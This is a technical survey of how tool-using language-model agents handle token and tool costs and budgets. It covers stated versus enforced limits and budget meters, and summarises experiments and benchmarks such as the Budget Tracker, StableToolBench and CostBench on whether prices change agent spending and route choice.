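# Cost and budget awareness in tool-using language-model agents

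## What agents spend and how a budget reaches them

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and continues until it gives an answer. In each round, the model's provider charges for the text that goes in and comes out. Many tools also have a fee per use, and an agent with a payment method can spend its user's money directly. Cost and budget awareness is an agent's ability to adjust what it does to these charges and any limit on them. Research on this is recent, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* as the first systematic study of tool-using agents under a budget.

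### The loop and its bill

The harness is the program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates more tokens in reply. If the reply requests a tool call, the harness runs the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. If the reply is a message to the user, the loop ends.

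Codex resends the whole history with every query, so the prompt keeps growing. If each round adds as much text as the first prompt held, the hundredth prompt is a hundred times as long as the first, and the hundred together contain 5,050 times as much text as the first. When a new prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the previous one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation from a cache, and the work then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. Cached input is therefore cheaper. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) lists prices for the model gpt-5.6-luna of 20 cents per million tokens of new input, 2 cents per million of cached input and 1.20 dollars per million of output, so an output token costs sixty times as much as a cached input token.

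Tool fees add to token costs and vary much more than token prices do. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a financial analyst's agent that can use a nearly free but noisy web search, a moderately priced database of company filings, or a premium data service that may use up most of the budget in one call.

Some actions also commit the user's money or goods. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an internal budget, which covers what the model's own generation consumes (mainly tokens), from an external budget, which covers what its actions commit in the world. In the paper's simulated warehouse, an agent orders stock under limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. These limits interact. More stock can raise revenue but fills the warehouse, and credit provides cash now but requires repayments later. A flat fee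 per call cannot represent these interactions, because the cost of an order depends on what the agent orders and when.

For tokens and priced calls, though, one sum is enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues define the unified cost of a task $x$ as

$$C(x) = c_{\text{token}}(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i(x)\,P_i$$

where $c_{\text{token}}$ is the total charge for tokens, $K$ is the number of tools, $c_i$ is how many times the agent actually called tool $i$, and $P_i$ is the price of one such call. An agent that buys goods needs a further term for what it paid.

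Suppose a user asks for a small company's revenue last year. In this example, with invented prices, a million tokens cost 2 dollars as new input, 20 cents as cached input and 10 dollars as output. A web search costs 1 cent, and a query to a filings database costs 40 cents. The agent searches the web, finds nothing reliable, queries the database and answers. That takes three requests to the model.

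| Request to the model | New input tokens | Cached input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reads the prompt, asks for a search | 6,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 2: reads the search results, asks for a database query | 3,000 | 6,000 | 500 |
| 3: reads the filing, writes the answer | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 15,000 | 2,000 |
| Charge | 2.0 cents | 0.3 cents | 2.0 cents |

Tokens cost 4.3 cents and the two tool calls cost 41 cents, so the task costs 45.3 cents. Without the cache, the token charge would be 7 cents. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that tool calls also add to the token charge, because the model has to read whatever a tool returns. A second search of the same size would add its 1-cent fee and about 1.3 cents in tokens, so the advertised price of a cheap tool can be less than half the cost of using it.

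### Stated and enforced limits

An agent's budget is the limit on its cost, the amount it actually spends. If the user in the example allows 50 cents, the run finishes with 4.7 cents left, enough for one or two more searches but not another database query.

The unit of a budget affects how an agent can save on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues set a maximum number of calls for each tool and work out the money afterwards, partly because it is hard to set a sensible token allowance in advance for a task with many steps. Liu, Tian and colleagues count only tool fees, which come to 41 cents in the example. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, use budgets in generated tokens, tool calls or steps, where a step is one turn of the model, however much it does in that turn. An agent can therefore save steps,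 but not calls, by making several calls in one turn.

Limits also differ in what happens when the agent reaches them. A stated limit is a number in the agent's context that nothing outside the agent enforces. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the documentation for a Claude feature, describes such a limit. The developer sets a number of tokens for the whole loop, and a running countdown appears in the model's context. Anthropic calls the number "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and warns that the model may exceed it when stopping midway through an action would do more harm than finishing. A separate setting, max_tokens, truncates the output, but it applies to each request separately, so a loop of many requests can stay within it on every request and still exceed the stated total.

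The harness applies an enforced limit by blocking a call or ending the run. Docker's *Budget* documents limits on dollars, tokens and working time for agents run with Docker's tools. A run that exceeds a limit stops with a message that names it. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) demonstrates a dollar cap on an agent session hosted by Anthropic, giving a research agent an open-ended brief and a cap of 10 cents. The platform checks the total only between requests to the model, so the request that exceeds the cap still finishes, and the session pauses at 12 cents. By then the agent has made eleven tool calls and written nothing. After Avilla raises the cap to 5 dollars, the agent resumes where it stopped and completes the brief for 1.83 dollars.

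Avilla's cap counts the model's tokens at list price. Such a cap, set at 10 cents, would not have stopped the revenue search above, which cost 45.3 cents in total but only 4.3 cents in tokens. A harness enforces a limit only on what it counts, so calling a budget "enforced" is incomplete without saying what is counted.

### Where the figure enters

A price or a budget can affect an agent's behaviour in several ways, and an experiment that uses one of them may provide little evidence about the others.

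The simplest place to state a budget is the opening prompt. Liu, Tian and colleagues begin every run with the system instructions, the user's question, the budget and a list of the available tools with their current prices. Prices can also go in the tool descriptions, which the harness already sends to tell the model what each tool does and what arguments it takes. The opening prompt doesn't change during the run, so an agent with no other information must find its earlier calls in a growing history and subtract their prices from the budget.

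A budget meter does the subtraction for it. In the scheme of Lamb and colleagues, if $b_t$ is what remains before turn $t$ and $\kappa(a_t)$ is the cost of the action taken there, then

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t)$$

and the harness writes the new figure, together with the original total, into the next observation that the agent reads. (The Budget Tracker of Liu, Wang and colleagues is another such meter.) The agent can then respond to the amount left and also to the fraction left.

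Meters can interfere with caching and can show the wrong figure. Caching works only while the beginning of the prompt stays identical, so changing a number near the top forces the provider to reprocess everything after it. For this reason, Anthropic advises developers not to update the figure themselves on every request. Anthropic's countdown counts each piece of text once, even if the developer's program sends it again. If a developer resends the full history and also lowers the remaining figure by hand, the countdown falls too fast and the agent finishes with budget left. If a program replaces a long history with a summary, the count restarts from the full total and overstates what is left, unless the developer passes the remaining amount along.

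A scoring rule need never appear in the agent's context at all. Liu, Tian and colleagues score a run as

$$R = J \cdot \mathbb{I}\left(\sum_t \text{cost}(a_t) \le B\right)$$

Here $J$ is the quality of the answer between 0 and 1, $B$ is the budget, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if total spending stays within the budget and 0 if it does not, so a perfect answer that goes one cent over budget scores 0. If researchers use such a rule only for evaluation, it changes how they rate the agent but not how the agent behaves, while using it as a training reward can change the model itself.

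The last route is the hard cut-off, which guarantees the limit (give or take one request, in Avilla's case) whether or not the agent has any information about it. A run that stays within the limit under a cut-off is therefore poor evidence that the agent was economizing.

### Three things "economizing" can mean

The weakest sense is budget compliance, which means that the agent finishes without exceeding its budget, for whatever reason. Liu, Tian and colleagues measure it as the feasible rate, the share of tasks on which the agent stays within budget. This rate reflects the agent's behavior only if the agent was free to exceed the budget. If the harness blocks every call that would do so, the feasible rate is 100% whatever the agent does. Lamb and colleagues therefore disable the cut-off when they measure what they call natural compliance, and they separately report how often the agent both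 solves the task and stays within budget.

Budget conditioning requires more than compliance, because the agent must change its actions when the price or the remaining budget changes. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *EcoAgent-Bench*, and the filings database illustrates it. Suppose an agent runs one search, finds nothing reliable and reports that the revenue figure is unavailable, which costs about 4 cents at the invented prices. It does exactly the same thing whether its budget is 20 cents, 50 cents or 5 dollars. It complies with all three budgets, but only because it gives up early. Stopping is the right decision at 20 cents, because the agent can't afford the database, but at 50 cents it could have bought the answer.

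To test whether an agent conditions its spending on price or budget, one must hold the task fixed and vary the price or the budget. Even then, a change in spending does not necessarily show good judgment, because an agent may respond to a larger budget by buying useless calls.

The third sense, spending only where the expected gain exceeds the cost, covers that gap. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, break the decision into need (whether the model can answer adequately without the tool), utility (the score with the tool minus the score without it) and affordability (whether the improvement is worth the cost). A model that already answers perfectly gains nothing from a call. A noisy search result can make a good answer worse, which makes the utility negative and the call a mistake even if it is free.

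When the budget allows only $K$ calls across a set of questions, the best allocation gives them to the $K$ questions with the largest positive gains. Suppose three questions arrive in order, a search would raise their scores by 0.1, 0 and 0.6, and the budget covers one search. An agent that searches on the first question stays within budget but gets only a sixth of the available gain. Wu, Lee and colleagues state that the ideal allocation is a benchmark computed in hindsight, because it requires knowing the outcome with and without the call for every question. A working agent has to guess. Someone also has to decide how much money a better answer is worth. Wu, Gong and colleagues express that decision as a weight $\lambda$. A correct answer within budget earns a fixed reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and a wrong answer within budget loses $\lambda$ times the cost.

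Common summary statistics obscure all of this. In an invented example, four agents face a hundred questions like the one about revenue. A search answers half of them, and the other half need the database, which always has the answer. Each question has a budget of 50 cents. All four agents search first, at the prices above.

| Agent | Average cost | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Never buys the database query | 4 cents | 50 |
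| Always buys it | 45 cents | 100 |
| Buys it when the search has failed | 25 cents | 100 |
| Buys it on a coin flip | 25 cents | 75 |

All four agents have a feasible rate of 100%. By average cost, the agent that never buys looks cheapest, and the agent that reads its search results looks the same as the one that flips a coin. By success alone, the agent that buys indiscriminately ties for first place. Cost per solved question is also misleading, because the agent that never buys spends only 8 cents, against 25 for the agent that reads its search results, but leaves half its users without an answer.

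Comparing both cost and success identifies the sensible agent here, but it doesn't show whether that agent takes its budget into account. If the agent would buy the same database queries with only 20 cents to spend, it is judging the evidence well but ignoring the limit. An average taken at a single budget can't reveal this.

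## What agents do when shown prices or a running budget

The simplest way to test whether prices or a running budget change what agents do is to compare runs with and without them. Three such experiments had different results. In one, coding agents with a live token meter behaved much as they did without it. In another, agents with a price list cut their spending by more than half. In the third, agents with a running count of their remaining searches spent somewhat more and answered more questions correctly.

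### A token meter without an effect

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports a negative result. Ramp sells software for managing company spending, so it has a commercial interest in the article's conclusion that spending should be controlled from outside the agent. The main agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Each task had a budget of 50,000 tokens and came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs reported in open-source projects.

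Ramp put a meter in the prompt that gave the tokens used and the tokens remaining, with a warning that exceeding the budget would stop the run and fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages, from models of several families, no agent mentioned the budget. Ramp says that success rates, average spending and the number of turns did not meaningfully change either. It then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, and again saw no change. It also offered a tool for requesting more budget, which the agent did not use once in over 5,000 turns. (Ramp went on to force a decision at the limit, which is a test of when agents stop.)

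The agents' silence about the figure is the weakest part of this evidence, because an agent can take a figure into account without mentioning it. Their unchanged spending is stronger evidence, but Ramp publishes no numbers for it, so a reader can't tell whether a 5% saving, for example, would have counted as a change. It is also hard to interpret the agents' not using the request tool, since an agent that expects to finish within 50,000 tokens has no reason to ask for more. However, Ramp later collected 100 runs that had reached the limit, and half of them would have succeeded with a larger budget.

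*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers from a related test. The main agent was qwen3-coder-30B, a small open model, which repaired short Python programs. After each attempt, the harness ran hidden tests and reported how many passed. The budget was 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts. The prompt included either a sentence stating the budget or a placebo of similar length, which said only that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. Each condition covered 136 tasks with four runs per task.

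| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced, no added sentence | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Agents that were told their token budget used six times that amount on average when nothing enforced it, only 8% less than agents given no budget. In 121 of the 544 runs with an unenforced budget, the agent continued until it hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs must account for most of the token use. About 128 of the 544 runs failed, so agents seem to have exceeded the budget mainly on tasks they couldn't solve.

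When the budget was enforced, telling agents what it was lowered the share of tasks they solved by 2.8 percentage points compared with the placebo (95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher). Nabi and colleagues also tried a countdown on every turn and an instruction to plan the work within the budget. No version came near a 10-point difference, which they had set in advance as the smallest they would consider meaningful.

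The placebo sentence raised success by 7.2 points over the same limit with no added sentence. Without the placebo for comparison, stating the budget would have looked like a 4.4-point improvement. Neither of the experiments with positive results has a placebo, so extra text of any kind might have produced part of their gains.

However, this experiment is seriously limited as a test of economizing. The harness prompted the agent for a complete program on every turn until one passed, for up to ten turns. The agent had no cheaper tool to switch to and no ordinary way to stop early, so even an agent that took the budget seriously could have done little except write shorter replies.

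### Priced tools and fewer calls

An agent that can choose among priced tools has more ways to save. Liu, Tian and colleagues tested this kind of agent on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark in which agents answer requests by calling online services, such as those that provide financial data. For each task they offered about 20 relevant tools, drew each tool's price at random between 5 and 50 credits, and set a budget of 50 credits. The agent received either no cost information or the budget, the price of every tool and, after each call, the total spent and the amount left. It could overspend in both conditions.

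| Model | Cost information | Feasible rate | Average cost | Average price per call | Solved within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | None | 34.5% | 102.1 | 28.2 | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Prices and running total | 67.2% | 43.4 | 24.2 | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | None | 24.7% | 145.8 | 27.8 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | Prices and running total | 87.6% | 38.1 | 20.1 | 48.5% |

This is a large effect, and most of the saving came from making fewer calls rather than choosing cheaper tools. The average price in the range is 27.5 credits, so agents without cost information paid about as much per call as they would have by picking tools at random. When shown prices, GPT-4.1 mini paid 14% less per call and GPT-5 nano 28% less. Dividing average cost by average price gives a rough count of calls, which fell from 3.6 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 5.2 to 1.9 for GPT-5 nano.

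The last column counts only runs that stayed within budget, so the increase could come entirely from better compliance, with no improvement in the answers. Among the runs that stayed within budget, the share with a correct answer fell from 55% to 46% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 73% to 55% for GPT-5 nano. This comparison is also imperfect, since the uninformed runs that happened to stay within budget were probably on easy tasks. But the drop fits Liu, Tian and colleagues' view that the more compliant model was too cautious. GPT-5 nano solved only 59% as many tasks as they found to be solvable within budget by exhaustive search.

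GPT-4.1 mini also still overspent on about a third of tasks, and GPT-5 nano on about an eighth. In one run, a user asks for Google's cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent notes that it has 50 credits and should be careful, then spends 38 of them on the cash flow statement. It then writes that it will use the remaining 12 credits to fetch the balance sheet, which costs 23. This brings the total to 61, and the agent notes that it has exceeded the budget. Other available tools would have supplied all three statements for 43 credits. The agent had every figure it needed and stated its remaining credits correctly, but it didn't compare them with the price of the next call.

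The experiment can't separate the effects of the prices, the budget and the running total, because the informed agents received all three together. The table also covers only one budget, so it doesn't show how closely spending follows the amount available.

### A search budget and higher accuracy

Liu, Wang and colleagues come closer to answering that question, although their best-known comparison doesn't answer it. They tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with answers that are hard to find on the web. The agents could search and open web pages, with a separate limit on each. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the default agent averaged 13.77 searches per question under a limit of 30 and 14.24 under a limit of 100. They describe this as a rigid strategy that doesn't take the budget into account.

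But the default agent has no information about its budget, so the limit could change its behaviour only by cutting it off. This happened on 9% of questions at a limit of 30 and on none at 100. Any agent in that position, however good at budgeting, should make nearly the same number of searches at both limits. The result does show that raising a limit is of little use if the agent doesn't know about it.

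The Budget Tracker shows the agent its remaining budget after every tool result and gives instructions for each budget level. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at a time and open two or three promising pages. With 10% to 30% left, it should send one focused query and open at most one page. Below 10%, it should avoid the depleted tool and return no answer if it remains uncertain and can't search further.

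Liu, Wang and colleagues advertise a 31.3% reduction in cost with comparable accuracy. Their figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp are as follows.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| Default | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| Default | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
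| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

The 31.3% saving is the drop from 9.9 cents for the default agent at a limit of 100 to 6.8 cents for the tracker at a limit of 10. Lowering the default agent's limit from 100 to 10 saves 47% without the tracker, and accuracy falls by 2.3 points. When both have a limit of 10, the tracker raises the cost by 31%, from 5.2 to 6.8 cents, and accuracy by 2.5 points. The agent with the tracker makes 8% more searches and opens 82% more pages.

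That may well be a good trade, since someone who wants about 12.7% accuracy gets it for less money with the tracker than by raising the limit to 100. But at the same limit, the agent with the tracker costs more per correct answer, about 53 cents against 50 cents for the default agent. "Budget awareness" here mostly means making better use of the allowance, as the tracker's status message instructs the agent to do.

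At a limit of 100, the tracker improved accuracy for all three models tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) on BrowseComp and two other search benchmarks. The gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 points, and some were about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

A smaller customer-service experiment gives better evidence of budget conditioning. In the retail part of τ²-bench, an agent uses tools to look up or change orders for simulated customers. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 114 retail tasks with limits of 10, 30 and 50 tool calls.

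| Limit on tool calls | Calls, default | Calls, with tracker | Success, default | Success, with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.29 | 5.38 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| 30 | 6.59 | 6.66 | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| 50 | 6.59 | 6.82 | 59.0% | 63.2% |

The default agent again doesn't know its limit, so the 5% fall in its calls when the limit drops from 50 to 10 is the effect of the cut-off. With the tracker, calls fall by 21%, and the agent succeeds more often than the default agent at the limit of 10. It seems to be really adjusting to the number of calls available. The tracker saved calls but not money, since runs with it at the limit of 10 cost 2.72 cents per task, compared with 2.64 cents for the default agent.

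### Why the results differ

Liu, Wang and colleagues ran the Budget Tracker with Gemini 3 Flash Preview on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent, the same benchmark and harness that Ramp used. Under a limit of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised the share of solved tasks from 36.8% to 55.4%. It is therefore unlikely that Ramp's result came from a difference between coding and searching, or from its minimal harness hiding the effect.

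(Ramp cites their paper for the claim that budgets work only when coupled to external tracking and planning systems. The tracker does need a program to count the calls, but it has no planning system and doesn't choose the agent's actions.)

The tracker hardly changed spending on these tasks. Average calls went from 46.0 to 45.7 and the token charge from 18.50 to 18.88 cents. A meter didn't make a coding agent spend less in either experiment, so the results conflict only on whether it makes the agent more successful.

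Much of the tracker's gain here probably comes from helping agents submit before the cut-off, which it can do without making them more frugal. An agent that doesn't know its limit can work up to the cut-off without submitting and lose everything. The default agent averaged 46 calls under a limit of 50, so many of its runs must have come close to the limit. Raising the limit to 60 lifted its success to 53.2%, which suggests that many runs had been only a few calls short. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), which used the same harness, added a count of commands used to each tool result because, without one, agents tended to use up the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. This is a remark about the paper's set-up, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the timing explanation.

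Ramp's meter carried an explicit warning about unsubmitted work, however, and Ramp still saw no improvement. Something else has to account for that.

Ramp and Nabi et al. stated budgets in tokens and found no benefit, while the experiments with positive results used tool calls or credits. A plausible reason is that an agent can know before it acts that a search will use one search from its budget, or that a database query costs 23 credits, but it can't know how many tokens a command will return or how many it will generate while thinking about the result. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) is a weak counterexample. It gave the model qwen-plus 67 tasks along with the available tools, their costs and a weight to put on cost, and concludes that the model did not manage its own tool selection under cost pressure. However, it tried only one prompt and presents the result as a descriptive reference.

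The Budget Tracker comes with a strategy for each level of the budget, while Ramp's meter gave only figures and a warning. Liu, Wang and colleagues don't report a version of the tracker with only the figures or only the advice. Some of the advice, such as sending several varied queries at once, might help a search agent whatever its budget. On BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6% even though the limit of 100 never stopped the default agent, so avoiding a cut-off can't explain the gain. Either the agent learned that it had plenty of budget left, or it benefited from better search instructions.

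Liu, Tian and colleagues saw spending fall by more than half when they supplied the costs and the running total, so detailed advice isn't necessary for an effect. General encouragement doesn't seem to be enough. An instruction to plan within the budget had no noticeable effect on the small coding models, and Ramp's efficiency grading had no effect on GPT-5.4.

A budget figure can change an agent's behavior more when the agent would exceed the limit without it. On StableToolBench, where two calls at the average price cost 55 credits and the budget was 50, between two thirds and three quarters of uninformed runs overspent. The tracker's results roughly fit this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, it added 18.6 points at a limit of 50 calls and 7.0 points at a limit of 70. In customer service, it added 7.7 points at a limit of 10 and between 2 and 4 points at looser limits.

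Loose limits don't explain the negative results, though. Ramp's limit was tight enough to stop at least 100 runs. Nabi and colleagues' limit ended 229 of the 544 runs in which the prompt stated it, and stating it still brought no benefit over the placebo. In that experiment, the agent at least had no way to use less of its budget, whereas Ramp's agent could have read fewer files or submitted earlier.

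**Models.** GPT-5 nano, which reasons at length before it acts, responded much more strongly to prices than GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5 nano but showed no response to Ramp's meter, so newer reasoning models may not respond more strongly. Differences in training could matter a good deal, but none of these experiments isolates their effect, because the model changes along with the task, the unit and the wording.

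The unit of the budget looks like the most promising explanation, mainly because it fits nearly all the results and there is a clear reason it would matter, but the evidence is still indirect. A direct test would run one model on SWE-bench Verified with the same limit expressed in tokens and in calls, each with and without the tracker's advice, and with a placebo message in place of the meter.

### Evidence from newer models

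None of the three experiments appears to have a published replication on the frontier models of late 2026. Nabi and colleagues planned to test a frontier model on larger software tasks but had no budget for the cloud service, so they left that test for others to run.

The nearest evidence comes from *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on jobs with millions of items, such as judging whether a product matches a shopper's search. Running the model on every item would have cost far too much, so the agent had to build something cheaper, such as a small program or a specialised model. Each run was limited to ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached input counting a tenth. The agent could call a tool at any time to check what remained, and its instructions included a warning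 that the harness would end the run at either limit.

Of 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and in eight of those the agent hadn't delivered the required file of answers. Four of the eight were GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Every agent had access to the budget tools, so the experiment can't show whether the results would have been worse without them. But even a recent model with clear warnings and an accurate meter can still run out of tokens before delivering its answers.

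In one of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol planned to keep "an eye on the budget to ensure I don't exceed it", according to a summary of its reasoning. It then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. Ramp's finding that agents never mention their budgets therefore doesn't hold for every model and set-up. But mentioning the budget didn't protect this agent, just as it didn't protect the one that bought Google's balance sheet. The meter's design may also have contributed, because it gave a figure only when the agent asked for it, and a single command could use up a large part of the budget before the agent checked again.

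The other 39 runs ended when the agent declared the job complete, which doesn't mean it had budgeted well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened one input file, received the first 49 lines with a notice that the output was truncated, and concluded that the job contained 49 items. It answered those and finished with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused.

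## How agents choose between cheap and expensive tools

When agents on StableToolBench received a price list, they saved money mainly by making fewer calls and moved only slightly towards cheaper tools. That experiment didn't require them to find the cheapest way of finishing a task, but CostBench (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does. Its agents know every price in advance and have several routes to the same result, so they can calculate which is cheapest. In EcoAgent-Bench (Wu, Gong and colleagues), the right purchase also depends on what the agent has already found. An expensive research tool is necessary for some questions and wasteful for others, and the agent can't tell which from the price list.

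### Many routes to one result

The tasks in CostBench simulate travel planning, such as finding a destination or restaurant that fits a user's wishes. Each task is a fixed sequence of steps in which the agent records the user's preferences, searches for candidates, filters them one or more times and selects one. Every step has its own tool, with a random price between 15 and 25 units. Combined tools perform several consecutive steps in a single call. A combined tool costs the sum of its steps' prices plus a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $0.1\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ steps, so it can be slightly cheaper or more expensive than the separate tools it replaces.

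Liu, Qian and colleagues instruct the agent to reach the answer at the lowest total cost, but they don't give it a budget. Each tool's description includes its price, and all routes lead to the same answer. The researchers leave out the one tool that would do the whole task in a single call.

An agent has to calculate because a combined tool can cost more or less than the separate tools it replaces. In a three-step example with invented prices, recording preferences (A) costs 18.20, searching (B) costs 22.40 and selecting (C) costs 16.90. A combined tool for the first two steps (AB) costs 40.40, which is 0.20 less than A and B separately. A combined tool for the last two (BC) costs 39.35, which is 0.05 more than the separate tools.

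| Route | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 18.20 + 22.40 + 16.90 | 57.50 |
| AB, then C | 40.40 + 16.90 | 57.30 |
| A, then BC | 18.20 + 39.35 | 57.55 |

Simple rules don't find the cheapest route here. Preferring combined tools isn't enough, because the cheapest and the most expensive routes both use one. The greedy rule that Liu, Qian and colleagues use as a baseline takes whichever available tool has the lowest price per step. It selects A (18.20 per step) over AB (20.20), then BC (about 19.68) over B (22.40), for a total of 57.55, the highest of the three routes.

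The number of routes that never repeat a step roughly doubles with each added step. A task with $n$ steps has $2^{n-1}-1$ such routes, or 3 for three steps, 15 for five and 127 for eight.

### How often agents find the cheapest route

The strictest measure in CostBench is exact match, the share of runs in which the agent's sequence of tool calls is identical to the cheapest route. It excludes failed calls and runs that never reach an answer. Overspending is what the agent paid minus the cost of the cheapest route. The table covers the 381 test tasks in which nothing changes during the run.

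| Agent | Exact match, five steps | Exact match, eight steps | Overspending, five steps | Same, without runs that had redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.8% | – | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| GLM-4.5 | 54.3% | – | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.5% | 1.6% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
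| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.9% | – | 2.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3% | 5.3% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | – | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Greedy rule | 10.8% | 3.4% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An agent that picked one of the 15 routes at random would pick the cheapest about 7% of the time, so Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o did not do much better than chance. GPT-5 found the cheapest route on nearly all the five-step tasks but missed it on a quarter of the eight-step ones.

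Liu, Qian and colleagues instructed the agents to list every possible route, add up the cost of each and pick the cheapest, and gave them an abstract example showing all seven routes for a four-step task. They then counted how many routes the agents listed. Models that listed a larger share tended to score higher, and the share fell as tasks grew longer. So many of the failures probably come from incomplete lists rather than from ignoring cost.

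A short program avoids the problem. Liu, Qian and colleagues themselves find the correct route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. They argue that language models are still necessary because real requests are vague. That's true of the first step, interpreting what the user wants, but they also note that the planning afterwards doesn't depend on the user's wishes. An agent that can run code could interpret the request itself and use the program to calculate the route.

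Exact match also makes failures look more expensive than they are. On five-step tasks, which cost about 100 units (an average of 20 per step), Llama 3.1 8B missed the cheapest route more than 90% of the time but overspent by only 0.3 units, or about 0.3%. Redundant calls, in which the agent repeats a step or continues after reaching the answer, can cost far more. Excluding runs with redundant calls reduces DeepSeek-V3.1's average overspending from 2.22 units to 0.20. On eight-step tasks, GPT-5 found the cheapest route twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but overspent more (0.31 units against 0.13). Without the runs that had redundant calls, GPT-5 overspent less (0.03 units against 0.12).

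Liu, Qian and colleagues increased the random part of the combined tools' prices, so that the routes differed more in cost. Agents then found the cheapest route more often, and the researchers conclude that the models are sensitive to cost. The result also suggests that the scores in the table understate how well agents would choose when their choice had a larger effect on cost.

GPT-5, a model from August 2025, is still the best performer in the version that Liu, Qian and colleagues published in July 2026, so newer models may do better on the longest tasks.

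### Changes during the task

CostBench can also disrupt a task in four ways while the agent is working on it, and the agent gets a message about only two of them. The last column below measures how much each kind of disruption changes the cheapest route, from 0 for no change to 1 for an entirely different sequence of calls.

| Disruption | What happens | Message to the agent | Change in the cheapest route |
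|---|---|---|---|
| Tool ban | The tool that the agent tries to call stops working | Yes | 0.54 |
| Price change | All tools get new random prices | No | 0.38 |
| Preference change | The user revises the request | Yes | 0.30 |
| Tool removal | Combined tools of a certain length disappear | No | 0.21 |

Price changes lowered scores the most. GPT-5's exact match fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40, while a tool ban lowered each by roughly 5 to 10 points. In the hardest price-change setting, GPT-5 matched the cheapest route on only 34.9% of tasks. On seven-step tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from about 45% to nearly 10% after three price changes, and Qwen3-14B's fell to zero after two. Preference changes lowered every model's score. Tool removal had mixed effects, probably because it leaves fewer routes to compare.

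A ban alters the cheapest route more than a price change does, so Liu, Qian and colleagues suggest that price changes are so hard because no message announces them, and the agent must notice the change before it can replan. The information is available, since the new prices are in the tool descriptions and the agent has instructions to check for changes at every step. Another possible reason is that a price change invalidates all the agent's cost calculations at once, while a ban rules out one tool and leaves the other calculations valid. Announcing the price change to half the agents could separate the two explanations, but Liu, Qian and colleagues did not do this.

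The price changes are also mild. The new prices follow the same formula as the old ones, so a combined tool still costs almost the same as its separate steps. An agent that ignored the change and kept its original route would usually lose a fraction of a unit. The 34.9% therefore shows that GPT-5 often fails to recompute an exact optimum, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would respond if its usual search tool became ten times as expensive.

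### Questions that need opposite decisions

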